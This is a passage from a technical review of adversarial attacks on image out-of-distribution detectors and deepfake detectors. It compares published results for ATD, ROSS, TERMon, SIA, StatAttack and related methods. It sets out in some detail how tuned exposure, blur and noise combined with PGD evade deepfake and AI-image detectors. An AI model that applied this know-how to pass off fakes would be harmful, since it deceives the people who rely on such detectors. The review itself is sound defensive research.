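| Dog, still counted as familiar | Accept | Get it flagged |
| Dog, now counted as OOD | Flag | Get it accepted |
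| House number | Flag | Get it accepted |

If the rule for labeling corrupted images is badly chosen, a search over corruptions will produce attacks that count as successful even though the detector's output is reasonable. If every foggy dog is labeled in-distribution, an attacker who wants false alarms will pick the fog that most raises the detector's OOD score, which may well be fog that hides the dog. The test then records a successful attack when the detector flags a picture of almost nothing. If every corrupted dog is labeled OOD, an attacker who wants the detector to accept one will pick the mildest corruption available, and the test will count it as an error when the detector accepts a perfectly good photograph.

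The evaluators therefore have to decide, before running any attack, which corruption types and severities leave a familiar image familiar. They could go by whether people can still name the object, or by whether the classifier still labels the corrupted image correctly. The classifier's label is easier to get and closer to a detector's purpose, but using it makes the correct response depend on the classifier, so the test could differ between two systems. Human judgement seems better for comparing detectors. The evaluators can leave out of the search any severities on which people disagree.

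Evaluators should decide an image's status after corrupting it but before applying PGD. PGD's small change doesn't alter what the picture shows, so the final image keeps the same status. If evaluators used the classifier's answer after PGD instead, the attack itself could change which response was correct.

### Attacking familiar and unfamiliar images together

By 2022 several research groups had proposed OOD detectors that they claimed could resist attacks. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) retested them on eight datasets of unfamiliar images, using end-to-end PGD, which follows the gradient of the detector's own score, with a budget of 8/255. The table gives some of the AUROCs, in percent, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

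| Detector | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| OSAD | 69.8 | 41.1 | 40.7 | 15.4 |
| ALOE | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| ATOM | 98.3 | 15.6 | 44.7 | 6.7 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

The vision transformer had no defence against attacks. OSAD and ALOE both train on attacked familiar images. OSAD also adds layers meant to remove the perturbation, while ALOE also trains on attacked outliers. The figures for both use the highest class probability as the score. ATD is Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method.

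Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that almost all earlier defences do worse than random guessing. This is true when the attacker changes both familiar and unfamiliar images, where the best earlier method had an AUROC of 41.5%. When the attacker changed only one kind, ALOE and a few others stayed above 50%. Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge that changing both gives the attacker two perturbation budgets for reversing the detector's ranking of a single pair. An attacker who only wants to get unfamiliar images accepted doesn't need to change the familiar ones, so the column for unfamiliar images is the fairer measure of that threat.

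The original evaluations were weaker. ALOE's used a budget of only 1/255 on CIFAR-10, and OSAD's attacked the classifier rather than the detector. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated OSAD's original attack on familiar images, its detection AUROC was 81.3%, but it fell to 54.4% when they attacked the detector itself. The classifier's accuracy was 77.7% under the attack on the detector and 41.9% under the attack on the classifier, so attacking one component is a poor test of the other.

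ATOM's AUROC was far lower when the attacker changed the familiar images, because its training includes attacked outliers but no attacked familiar images. Its 44.7% AUROC for attacks on unfamiliar images is harder to explain. Under Chen and colleagues' strongest plain PGD, ATOM missed 26.88% of unfamiliar images while accepting 95% of familiar ones, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.7312 × 0.95, or about 69%. The gap could come from the different unfamiliar images used in the two evaluations or from ATOM's heavy dependence on its training outliers.

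ATD trains a separate network, called a discriminator, to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The discriminator doesn't see the pixels. It receives features, the inner activity of an adversarially trained classifier, from three sources:

- familiar images attacked to look unfamiliar
- outliers attacked to look familiar
- a generator, a network that learns to produce features that the discriminator mistakes for familiar ones

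Most of ATD's robustness depends on the classifier that supplies its features. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced that classifier with an ordinary one, the AUROC with both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images attacked fell from 69.3% to 2.9%. They ran 100 steps of PGD against ATD and ten against most of the earlier detectors, so the comparison is, if anything, unfair to ATD. None of these tests included image corruption.

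### Sixteen detectors against attacks on the classifier

Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 post-hoc detectors, which work with an already trained classifier, on adversarial examples made from familiar images. The attacks targeted only the classifier, so the results show whether OOD detectors flag adversarial examples, but not whether they withstand an attacker who tries to evade them.

The table gives the AUROCs, in percent, of four of the detectors against two attacks. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier err. PGD had a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

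| Detector | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 43.6 | 86.9 | 4.1 | 60.8 |
| SCALE | 34.5 | 81.7 | 0.2 | 57.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.5 | 79.6 | 99.95 | 49.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 82.7 | 85.8 | 95.2 | 65.1 |

Detectors that rely on the classifier's confidence did much better against DeepFool than against PGD, probably because DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the classifier unsure. SCALE, the newest of the 16 detectors, was nearly always wrong about PGD examples on ImageNet.

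Lorenz and colleagues consider all 16 detectors inadequate, though they credit the two based on Mahalanobis distance with partial success. That success is weak evidence of robustness, since an attacker can target Mahalanobis distance too. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues did so, attacking only the familiar images, the vision transformer's AUROC fell from 99.5% to 13.6%. They used different networks, but Lorenz and colleagues' results give no reason to think the other two Mahalanobis detectors would do better.

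Lorenz and colleagues propose testing OOD detectors at four levels, starting with strong standard attacks, then larger datasets, countermeasures and adaptive attacks. They want developers to do at least the first level. They include adaptive attacks for completeness but don't believe that defending against them is the ultimate goal for OOD detectors.

This is a sensible position for a detector meant to catch worn-out sensors or new kinds of objects, since neither involves anyone trying to evade it. But a developer who takes this position can't also present the detector as a defence against attackers. Testing a detector only against attacks on the classifier, as Lorenz and colleagues' first level allows, could lead people to confuse the two uses.

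### Measuring the stability of the score

Stoica and colleagues' detector, ROSS, needs no training, on attacked images or any others. It adds random noise to an image 25 times, computes an existing familiarity score for each noisy copy, and takes the median. An attacker who changes the scores of only a few copies barely moves the median. ROSS also uses the copies to measure how unstable the score is, because Stoica and colleagues expect unfamiliar images to have less stable scores.

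They measure instability by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the scores from their median. Suppose there are only five copies, and a dog's scores are 0.84, 0.88, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.97. The median is 0.90. The distances from it are 0.06, 0.02, 0, 0.01 and 0.07, so the median absolute deviation is 0.02. An apple with scores of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.96 and 1.00 has the same median but a deviation of 0.10.

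The final score is

$$S_{\text{ROSS}}=\min(S_{95},m)+\max(0,m-S_{95})\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{d}\Big),$$

where $m$ is the median and $d$ the deviation. $S_{95}$ is a cutoff that 95% of familiar images exceed, and $\lambda$, usually 0.05, sets the size of the bonus for stability. (It isn't a detection threshold here.) With a cutoff of 0.7, the dog scores 0.7 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 1.4 and the apple scores 0.7 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.0. The cutoff matters because some very unfamiliar images have low but stable scores. An image with a median of 0.4 gets no bonus, however stable it is.

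Stoica and colleagues compare ROSS with PRO, which perturbs each image to lower its familiarity score before scoring it. They expected PRO to be more robust to attacks that lower the score than to attacks that raise it. The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10 in percent. The base score, fDBD, estimates how far an image lies from the classifier's decision boundaries.

| Detector | PGD-min, 4/255 | PGD-max, 4/255 | PGD-min, 8/255 | PGD-max, 8/255 |
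|---|---|---|---|---|
| fDBD alone | 58.9 | 43.5 | 35.5 | 17.9 |
| PRO with fDBD | 72.4 | 47.6 | 54.1 | 19.6 |
| ROSS with fDBD | 74.3 | 74.6 | 59.1 | 58.8 |

PRO does help mainly in one direction, while ROSS is about equally robust in both. The evidence is less clear for ODIN, which perturbs images to raise their scores and should therefore resist PGD-max better. At 4/255 it did so on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 31.4% under PGD-max and 27.8% under PGD-min, but on CIFAR-10 the figures were 25.9% and 50.4%. (Stoica and colleagues' discussion swaps the two CIFAR-100 figures.)

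ROSS is equally robust in both directions, but not very robust in either. At 8/255 it is not far above chance on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 its AUROC with fDBD was 42.6% under PGD-min and 44.7% under PGD-max. Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that adversarially trained defences may still be preferable against stronger attacks.

More noise reduces the drop in AUROC under attack, but it also lowers AUROC without an attack. With GEN, another base score, noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 gave a CIFAR-10 AUROC of 91.2% without an attack and 18.9% under PGD-max at 8/255. With the usual standard deviation of 0.1, the figures were 84.7% and 54.3%. With 0.25, they were 58.8% and 50.5%, so the attack had little effect mainly because the detector was already not much better than chance.

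These results also depend on how well the attack targeted ROSS. PGD followed the gradient of the base score on the image without noise, not the gradient of the ROSS score. The supplement to *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* describes a more direct attack on ROSS that averages gradients over random noise. In a test on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 with five noise samples, that attack was weaker than plain PGD, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher. Stoica and colleagues argue that the noise is too small for averaging to help and that averaged gradients are less precise.

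They may be right, but five samples are too few to tell. The random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of samples, so averaging five samples leaves about 45% of the error of a single sample, and averaging 100 would leave 10%. Carlini and Wagner also averaged over random settings to break Feinman and colleagues' detector. When an averaged attack is weaker than plain PGD, that is a reason to improve the attack before concluding that ROSS resists it.

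### Corruption and attack on the same monitor

TERMon is a small hardware monitor for chips that run classifiers in devices such as sensors and vehicles. For every image, it receives eight numbers:

- the mean and standard deviation of the input
- three summaries of the classifier's inner activity
- the highest class probability, its lead over the next highest, and the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how spread out they are

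Sateesan and Dushku used clean training images to set a normal range for each number, separately for each predicted class. TERMon flags the image if any number falls outside its range. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 1% and measured 1.03% on clean test images.

This strict setting makes the results on corruption and attack easy to compare. At the highest severity, TERMon flagged 76.2% of images with the contrast corruption, 15.3% with fog, 5.7% with changed brightness, 5.1% with impulse noise, 4.1% with snow, and less than 2.3% with any other type. It flagged 16.1% of the PGD examples that fooled the classifier at 8/255, a bypass rate of 83.9%, and 1.3% for FGSM. These attacks were zero-knowledge, meaning the attacker didn't know about the monitor, so Sateesan and Dushku don't claim that TERMon is robust to attacks.

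The monitor flagged 16.1% of the successful PGD examples with separate ranges for each class, but only 4.1% with one set of ranges for all classes. If PGD makes the classifier label a dog as a truck, the eight numbers may be normal for images in general but unusual for trucks.

Contrast is easy to detect because it changes one of the eight numbers directly. A threshold on the input's standard deviation alone caught 82.4% of the contrast-corrupted images. PGD could do little to hide this. A perturbation that moves no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$ satisfies

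$$\operatorname{sd}(c(x)+\delta)\le\operatorname{sd}(c(x))+\varepsilon.$$

Suppose lowering the contrast reduces the standard deviation of the pixel values from 0.25 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, PGD can raise it to 0.081 at most. If the monitor's normal range starts at 0.10, PGD cannot bring the image back into that range.

An attacker who can choose the corruption would therefore avoid severe contrast changes and start with something like blur, which TERMon rarely flags, so the 76.2% is nearly irrelevant to a stacked attack. The 16.1% isn't enough to judge such an attack either, because it comes from images that were clean before PGD.

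### Perturbing corrupted images

In *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) ran a gradient attack on corrupted images. Their statistical indistinguishability attack (SIA) perturbs a batch of images so that, as a group, they produce the same internal network activity as normal images.

To compare two groups, SIA uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let $k$ be a similarity between the inner activity of two images, which is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they differ. With $a$ and $a'$ for attacked images and $n$ and $n'$ for normal ones,

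$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\operatorname{avg}k(a,a')+\operatorname{avg}k(n,n')-2\operatorname{avg}k(a,n).$$

If attacked images have an average similarity of 0.8 to one another, normal images 0.5 to one another, and the two groups 0.4 to each other, the result is 0.8 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.5. If all three averages are 0.5, the result is 0, and this test can't separate the groups.

SIA uses PGD to minimise

$$\gamma\sum_i\mathrm{MMD}_i+\sum_j L_j,$$

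where $i$ runs over the network's layers and $j$ over the attacked images, $L_j$ is the classifier's loss for the target class, and $\gamma$ is a weight. The attack has to cover all the layers. When Kaya and colleagues matched only the fifth layer of a CIFAR-10 network, a detector at that layer caught 3% of batches, while one at the fourteenth layer caught them all.

The corruption experiment used test images from Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, with snow added. The detector compared a batch of images with normal ones to see whether the data had changed. It detected the change every time with batches of 100 snowy images, but never after SIA had perturbed the snowy images, even with batches of 300.

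This was a stacked attack, but Kaya and colleagues chose the snow in advance rather than searching for the best corruption. The detector also judges whole batches, so the result doesn't directly apply to one that judges single images. The experiment shows that the perturbation hid the snow, but not whether the classifier still made the errors that snow causes. Making the inner activity look normal may also have removed some of those errors, which would make the hidden corruption much less dangerous.

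SIA, used without a corruption, also works against detectors for single images. On images of house numbers given to a CIFAR-10 network, the OOD detector ReAct had a false-positive rate of 19% at a true-positive rate of 95%. SIA with a budget of 0.01 raised the false-positive rate to 95%, the same as random guessing.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues and Lorenz and colleagues tested attacks without corruptions, while Stoica and colleagues left real-world corruptions to future work. A combined test would be especially informative for ROSS, because its bonus depends on both the height and the stability of the score, and a corruption and PGD could each reduce a different one. Take the dog with a median of 0.90, a deviation of 0.02 and a ROSS score of 1.4, and suppose the detector accepts scores of at least 0.95:

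| | Median | Deviation | ROSS score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.90 | 0.02 | 1.40 | accepted |
| Light fog | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | accepted |
| PGD-min | 0.80 | 0.02 | 1.05 | accepted |
| Light fog, then PGD-min | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.85 | flagged |

These numbers are invented, and fog may not affect stability this way. But on this image, the false alarm would occur only in the combined test, so separate tests would not reveal it.

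Chen and colleagues used their stacked attack on ATOM only to try to get unfamiliar images accepted. A test of the opposite direction would corrupt familiar images within preset limits and then run PGD to get them flagged. With an outdoor camera, natural fog could serve as the corruption, and the attacker would only need to add the small perturbation.

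## Optimised natural degradations against deepfake detectors

StatAttack, introduced in *Evading DeepFake Detectors via Adversarial Statistical Consistency* (Hou, Guo and colleagues, 2023), uses gradients to tune the corruption and the small perturbation together. In the stacked attacks by Chen and colleagues and by Kaya and colleagues, the corruption stayed fixed while PGD ran. StatAttack targets deepfake detectors, which label a picture of a face as real or fake. It only has to make the detector label a fake as real, because there is no separate classifier to fool.

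### How generated faces differ from photographs

StatAttack assumes that detectors rely on measurable differences between real and generated images. Hou and colleagues list three, all found in images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older family of image generators:

- Some GANs produce few very dark or fully white areas. Brightening some regions of a fake and darkening others fills in the missing values.
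- GAN images contain too much high-frequency detail, meaning rapid change from one pixel to the next. Blur removes some of it.
- GANs leave regular high-frequency patterns. Random noise hides them.

These repairs can interfere with one another, since noise puts back some of the rapid change that blur has just removed.

### Three tunable degradations

StatAttack changes a fake image $x$ in a fixed order, exposure first, then blur, then noise:

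$$P(x)=P_n(P_b(P_e(x))).$$

The exposure step adds a value $E_i$ to the logarithm of each pixel value, which multiplies the value by $e^{E_i}$. With $E_i=0.2$, a value of 100 becomes 122. Hou and colleagues compute $E$ as a degree-11 polynomial in the pixel's coordinates to make exposure vary smoothly across the picture. The polynomial has only 78 coefficients, whatever the picture's size. The attack can also shift control points that bend the coordinates, and a penalty discourages large coefficients and uneven shifts.

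The blur step replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. A neighbour at horizontal distance $u$ and vertical distance $v$ gets a weight proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{u^2+v^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is a separate blur strength for each pixel. (The paper prints $2\pi$ in place of the usual 2.) The attack can therefore blur one cheek and leave the eyes sharp. Hou and colleagues set the kernel size to 3, so only adjacent pixels count. The central pixel keeps 62% of the weight at $\sigma_i=0.5$ and 20% at $\sigma_i=1$, and however large $\sigma_i$ gets, the result can't be blurrier than a plain 3×3 average.

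StatAttack's noise step adds a separately chosen amount to every pixel value, up to a limit that Hou and colleagues don't give. Its exposure step has a penalty but no limit. The total change to an image is therefore not directly comparable with a PGD budget.

### Matching two groups of images

To tune all of this, StatAttack uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the measure of difference between two groups that Kaya and colleagues also used. It minimises

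$$\mathrm{MMD}\big(P(\mathcal F),\mathcal R\big)+\lambda_a\|a\|_2^2+\lambda_\varphi\|\nabla\varphi\|_2^2,$$

where $\mathcal F$ is a set of fakes, $\mathcal R$ a set of real faces, $a$ the exposure coefficients and $\varphi$ the control points. The MMD compares the activity of the detector's global pooling layer, close to its output, on the two sets. For 40 rounds, the attack computes the gradient and moves every parameter a step in the direction that lowers the loss. (The paper gives the two penalties minus signs, which would reward rough exposure and is presumably a misprint.)

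This loss doesn't include the detector's output. Hou and colleagues reason that a perturbation aimed at one detector's output may move a fake just across that detector's decision boundary, where another detector still labels it fake. An image whose features resemble those of real faces should fool both. To support this, they blurred faces from StarGAN, a GAN that edits hair colour and other attributes. As the blur increased, the excess high-frequency detail and the MMD fell together. This is a correlation for one generator and one degradation, so the transfer results are a better test of the idea.

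### Chaining the degradations in layers

The stronger version, MStatAttack, uses three layers. Each applies the three degradations side by side to the previous layer's output and blends the results with the unaltered input:

$$x^k=w_e^kP_e(x^{k-1})+w_b^kP_b(x^{k-1})+w_n^kP_n(x^{k-1})+w_x^kx^{k-1}.$$

The four weights in a layer are positive and add up to 1. Suppose a pixel value is 100 before a layer, and exposure would change it to 130, blur to 96 and noise to 104. If the weights are 0.2 for exposure, 0.3 for blur, 0.1 for noise and 0.4 for the input, the layer's output is 26 + 28.8 + 10.4 + 40, or about 105, which becomes the next layer's input.

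The attack tunes the weights of all three layers along with the degradations' own parameters. It can leave out a degradation by giving it almost no weight, or preserve the face by giving the input more weight. Hsiung and colleagues also blended altered images, but only to compute gradients for choosing the order of the alterations, whereas MStatAttack uses the blend as the attacked image.

### The 2023 measurements

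Hou and colleagues attacked six detectors. Four were standard image networks (ResNet, EfficientNet, DenseNet and MobileNet), and two, DCTA and DFTD, examine an image's frequencies. The fakes were face swaps from the FaceForensics++ collection, edited faces from StarGAN, and entirely synthetic faces from StyleGANv2 and ProGAN. Without an attack, the detectors were 91.5% to 100% accurate.

With full access to one of the four standard networks, StatAttack succeeded on 95.7% to 100% of fakes. VMI-FGSM, a gradient attack designed to transfer between networks, succeeded on 95.1% to 100% with a budget of 8/255, so natural degradations weren't needed to fool a known detector. They helped against unknown detectors. The table shows the average percentage of fakes that fooled the other three networks after an attack on ResNet.

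| Fakes | PGD | VMI-FGSM | StatAttack | MStatAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 55.9 | 57.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| StyleGANv2 | 29.4 | 28.7 | 54.9 | 58.8 |
| StarGAN | 18.3 | 50.7 | 56.2 | 59.9 |
| ProGAN | 14.5 | 27.7 | 67.3 | 65.2 |

Across all 48 transfers between the four networks, the extra layers raised the success rate by an average of 3.5 points, but they lowered it in six of the eight transfers from ResNet to the frequency-based detectors. StatAttack's success rate in those transfers ranged from 11.2% to 25.6%, still well above 8.3%, the best result from an ordinary gradient attack.

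Hou and colleagues measure image quality with BRISQUE, an automatic score that is higher for worse-looking images. In the attacks on ResNet, StatAttack's scores were within 0.4 points of PGD's on every dataset, and MStatAttack's were somewhat better. But BRISQUE is computed from the attacked image alone, so it doesn't measure how much the attack changed the face.

*Take Fake as Real* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reran StatAttack on pictures of many subjects and compared the attacked images with the originals using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that is 1 for identical images. StatAttack averaged 0.60, 0.53 and 0.58 on three datasets, while PGD with a budget of 20/255 averaged 0.70, 0.63 and 0.72. If StatAttack also changed the faces this much in the 2023 tests, some of its advantage over PGD at 8/255 came from changing the images more.

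Xie and colleagues measured average success rates of only 26.0%, 45.9% and 39.9% for StatAttack, even with full access to the detectors. They argue that matching feature distributions works on faces but not on images of varied subjects. That is plausible, but their gradient attacks look faulty. On one detector, PGD never succeeded, despite full access and a budget of 20/255. Such a failure usually means the search went wrong, and the same problem may have affected their StatAttack.

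### Combinations and single degradations

Hou and colleagues also attacked ResNet with one or two of the three degradations and tested the resulting images on the other detectors. The table gives the percentage of fakes that fooled each detector.

| Degradations | EfficientNet | DenseNet | MobileNet | DCTA | DFTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 22.5 | 38.6 | 32.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Exposure | 26.8 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 11.4 | 14.2 |
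| Blur | 10.3 | 11.7 | 16.5 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Exposure and blur | 37.5 | 31.0 | 43.4 | 17.1 | 20.5 |
| Blur and noise | 39.5 | 33.7 | 40.5 | 10.5 | 13.3 |
| Exposure and noise | 57.1 | 70.3 | 65.4 | 10.7 | 12.9 |

Exposure and noise together fooled the three standard networks far more often than either did alone. On EfficientNet, the combined attack's success rate was 57.1%, higher than the sum of the separate rates, 49.3%. If the tests used the same images, at least 7.8% of the fakes evaded the detector only when the attack combined the two. On DenseNet and MobileNet, the sum is higher than the combined rate, so the averages don't show whether any fakes needed both to evade detection.

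Adding a second degradation sometimes weakened the attack. Blur combined with noise fooled DenseNet less often than noise alone, and exposure combined with noise did slightly worse than exposure alone against both frequency-based detectors. The attack tuned its parameters on ResNet, and what makes a combination work better there may not help against other detectors.

Xie and colleagues found the same unevenness using corruptions at fixed, untuned strengths. Blur alone fooled the detector FatFormer 18% of the time, and blur followed by JPEG compression fooled it 87% of the time. On another detector, UnivFD, adding JPEG compression to blur reduced the success rate from 12% to 2%.

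These experiments don't show that chaining degradations works better than using a stronger single one. Two degradations usually change an image more than one, and Hou and colleagues didn't strengthen the single ones to match. The ablation also doesn't name its dataset, and it has no row for all three degradations together, so it can't show what the third one adds.

The noise-only results help separate the effect of the loss from that of the degradations, because noise alone differs from PGD mainly in using the new MMD loss. Its transfer rates on the standard networks, 22.5% to 38.6%, fall within PGD's range of 10.1% to 60.0% when transferring from ResNet, so the loss alone doesn't obviously explain StatAttack's advantage.

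### Joint tuning or two steps

If the exposure and blur stayed fixed, StatAttack's noise step would amount to PGD around a corrupted image, with a different loss. StatAttack tunes exposure, blur and noise together, so it can revise the corruption as the noise develops, whereas a greedy search fixes the corruption before PGD starts. It can also find corruptions that no list contains, such as a slightly darkened forehead with blur along the jaw. On a 256×256 image it adjusts 65,536 blur strengths, one per pixel, while Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark offers five levels of each blur.

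A search over a list of degradations can try both blur and pixelation, whereas gradient descent only moves to nearby settings and can't jump from one to the other. The search can also use JPEG compression or any other program without a gradient, and it needs only the detector's scores.

Joint tuning doesn't necessarily take more compute. If each gradient step counts as three forward passes, StatAttack's 40 steps amount to 120, compared with 196 for the greedy search and PGD. This count excludes the compute needed to apply the degradations and run the real images. Adding layers to MStatAttack makes each step slower, but the detector still runs only once per step.

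Hou and colleagues didn't compare joint tuning with a two-step attack. Joint tuning has more freedom, but that doesn't guarantee a stronger attack, as Hsiung and colleagues found with classifiers. A fair comparison on a deepfake detector would give both methods the same loss and the same limits on each degradation.

An attack can combine degradations without using gradients. Xie and colleagues' attack, R²BA, applies blur, JPEG compression, noise and a spot of light, with eight adjustable settings. It starts with 100 random combinations of settings and, for up to ten rounds, moves each towards its own best combination so far and the best found by any of them. This needs at most 1,000 runs of the detector, whereas trying every combination of five values per setting would take $5^8$, or 390,625. R²BA averaged 88.3% to 96.6% success on the three datasets, but the permitted changes were severe,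 including JPEG quality as low as 10 out of 100.

### Newer detectors

The 2023 success rates are weak evidence about current detectors, but more recent studies show that gradient attacks still work. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six network architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of fakes. They attacked each detector with 2,000 fakes, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. AutoAttack fooled the detector it targeted 99.78% of the time. CW-EOT, which averages its loss over slightly moved, rotated and noisy copies of each image, succeeded 99.96% of the time.

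On detectors other than the one attacked, the average success rate was only 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for CW-EOT. Rates varied widely between pairs of detectors. AutoAttack's transfer rate rose by 22.3 points when the two detectors shared an architecture, while CW-EOT's rose most when they shared pretraining (21.3 points) or training fakes (19.0 points). The detectors Hou and colleagues used for each dataset probably shared training data, which would have raised the transfer rates of every attack they tested.

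Mamede and colleagues also counted a detector as beaten on an image if at least one perturbation made on a sufficiently different detector fooled it. By this measure the average success rate was 64.48%, even though the source and target never shared an architecture and the source's training data never included all of the target's fakes. An attacker who couldn't check the target's answers wouldn't know which perturbation to use, so this isn't the success rate they should expect. But the result shows that a low average transfer rate is poor evidence of robustness. The detectors were also weak before any attack, with an average AUROC of 75.3% on a mixture of fakes, though the success rates count only fakes that the target initially caught.

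A public contest gave a more realistic test, because the attackers couldn't see the final detectors. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, entered fakes altered by PGD, with JPEG compression simulated inside the attack. The fakes evaded 90% of the organisers' detection and 57.6% of the other participants'. The attack used a fixed compression quality and didn't tune it.

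Some newer detectors use an image generator's autoencoder, which compresses and then reconstructs an image, instead of a trained classifier. The autoencoder reproduces its own generator's images more accurately than photographs, so a small reconstruction error suggests a fake. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) used PGD to increase that error for fakes. They tested three such detectors, AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD, on 100 photographs and 300 images from three recent generators. AUROC generally fell to 50% or below with a perturbation budget of 3/255 or 4/255.

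Neither Mamede and colleagues nor Demchenko and colleagues tuned a combination of natural degradations. The small movements and noise in CW-EOT are random and serve only to make the perturbation more reliable, while Demchenko and colleagues applied JPEG compression and blur after the attack. In principle, an attacker could target reconstruction-based detectors by tuning exposure, blur and noise together to raise the reconstruction error. Such an attack might be easier to catch. RDD has an optional second score that checks how well a generator can denoise the compressed image, and in a test on 100 fakes this score became more reliable as the perturbation grew.

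Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors from 2024 and 2025 in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*. They considered using StatAttack but decided against it because they were concerned that its noise would spoil the images. They couldn't measure this because Hou and colleagues' attacked images aren't public. They used fakes with altered content instead, and six of the seven detectors were at most 66% accurate. The detectors were therefore fragile, but the test didn't measure how they would handle tuned exposure and blur.

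As a defence, *Robust Deepfake Detection* (2026) trains on random chains of up to 15 degradations, drawn from 18 kinds that include blur, noise and colour changes. This covers far more combinations than StatAttack can produce with three degradations, but it doesn't search for the most harmful ones. Such a search made training more effective in Hsiung and colleagues' experiments on classifiers.

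## Fixed corruptions combined with finished attacks

Social media platforms usually shrink and compress uploaded pictures. This processing corrupts an adversarial image after the attack, whereas a stacked attack applies the corruption first. Two studies have combined finished attacks with corruptions that were fixed in advance rather than found by a search. In one, shrinking and compression weakened faint perturbations aimed at detectors of AI-generated images. In the other, random noise made visible adversarial patches more effective against classifiers.

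### Perturbed images after an upload

*Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that label an image as real or AI-generated. UnivFD and DRCT-CLIP build on CLIP, a large network pre-trained on captioned images. Corvi and DRCT-ConvB are convolutional networks, which depend more on fine pixel detail. The 1,500 test images, half of them real, came from Synthbuster, Chameleon (whose fakes people had failed to tell from photographs) and a set of GPT-4o images.

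The attacker can't see inside the target detector and has a budget of 8/255. Mavali and colleagues ran five attacks:

- PGD on one of the other detectors
- an ensemble attack, which is PGD on the averaged gradients of the other three detectors
- a diverse-input attack, which adds random changes such as resizing to every step of the ensemble attack
- a universal attack, which uses one perturbation for all images
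- a query attack, which estimates gradients from up to 500 of the target's answers

They then degraded the attacked images at one of two levels. The medium level, meant to match ordinary social media processing, shrinks an image to 75% of its size and applies JPEG compression at quality 50. The high level blurs the image, shrinks it to 50%, compresses it at quality 20 and adds Gaussian noise. Both levels are simulations because the platforms' terms of service prohibit most live tests.

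Degradation lowers a detector's performance even without an attack, so the attack's effect must be measured against degraded but unattacked images. The table makes this comparison for PGD, using AUROCs in percent averaged over detectors and collections.

| Degradation | No attack | After PGD | Points lost to degradation | Further points lost to PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 48.8 | 0 | 38.7 |
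| Medium | 80.1 | 57.6 | 7.4 | 22.5 |
| High | 66.6 | 56.5 | 20.9 | 10.1 |

Medium degradation left a little over half of PGD's effect and high degradation left about a quarter, but the detectors didn't become useful again. At a 5% false-positive rate and without an attack, they caught 59.7% of clean generated images and 34.8% of highly degraded ones. They caught 18.2% after PGD alone and only 11.1% after PGD and high degradation. High degradation raised the AUROC under PGD from 48.8% to 56.5% because it partly undid the attack's reversal of the ranking, but it also removed much of what the detectors rely on.

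The averages combine very different detectors. High degradation alone reduced DRCT-ConvB's AUROC from 85.6% to 46.8%, which is already slightly worse than chance, so an attack had almost nothing left to destroy. UnivFD hardly suffered from degradation and is therefore the best case for seeing what remains of each attack:

| Attack on UnivFD | No degradation | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 89.5 | 89.7 |
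| PGD on DRCT-CLIP | 18.0 | 61.5 | 64.0 |
| PGD on DRCT-ConvB | 80.5 | 85.1 | 68.3 |
| Ensemble | 0.0 | 51.5 | 63.7 |
| Diverse input | 0.1 | 6.0 | 47.9 |
| Universal | 28.6 | 79.4 | 65.3 |
| Query | 66.2 | 76.6 | 68.7 |

At the medium level, every attack lost some of its effect. The universal perturbation lost most of it, while the diverse-input attack lost very little.

The results at the high level are harder to explain. PGD on DRCT-ConvB lowered UnivFD's score by 10.9 points without degradation but by 21.4 points after high degradation, although blur and compression should have removed part of the perturbation. Perhaps heavy degradation leaves images closer to the decision boundary, where a small remnant of the attack matters more. Or the clean and attacked images may not have gone through exactly the same processing. A useful control would have been to add a random perturbation of the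 same size to each image and degrade it in the same way.

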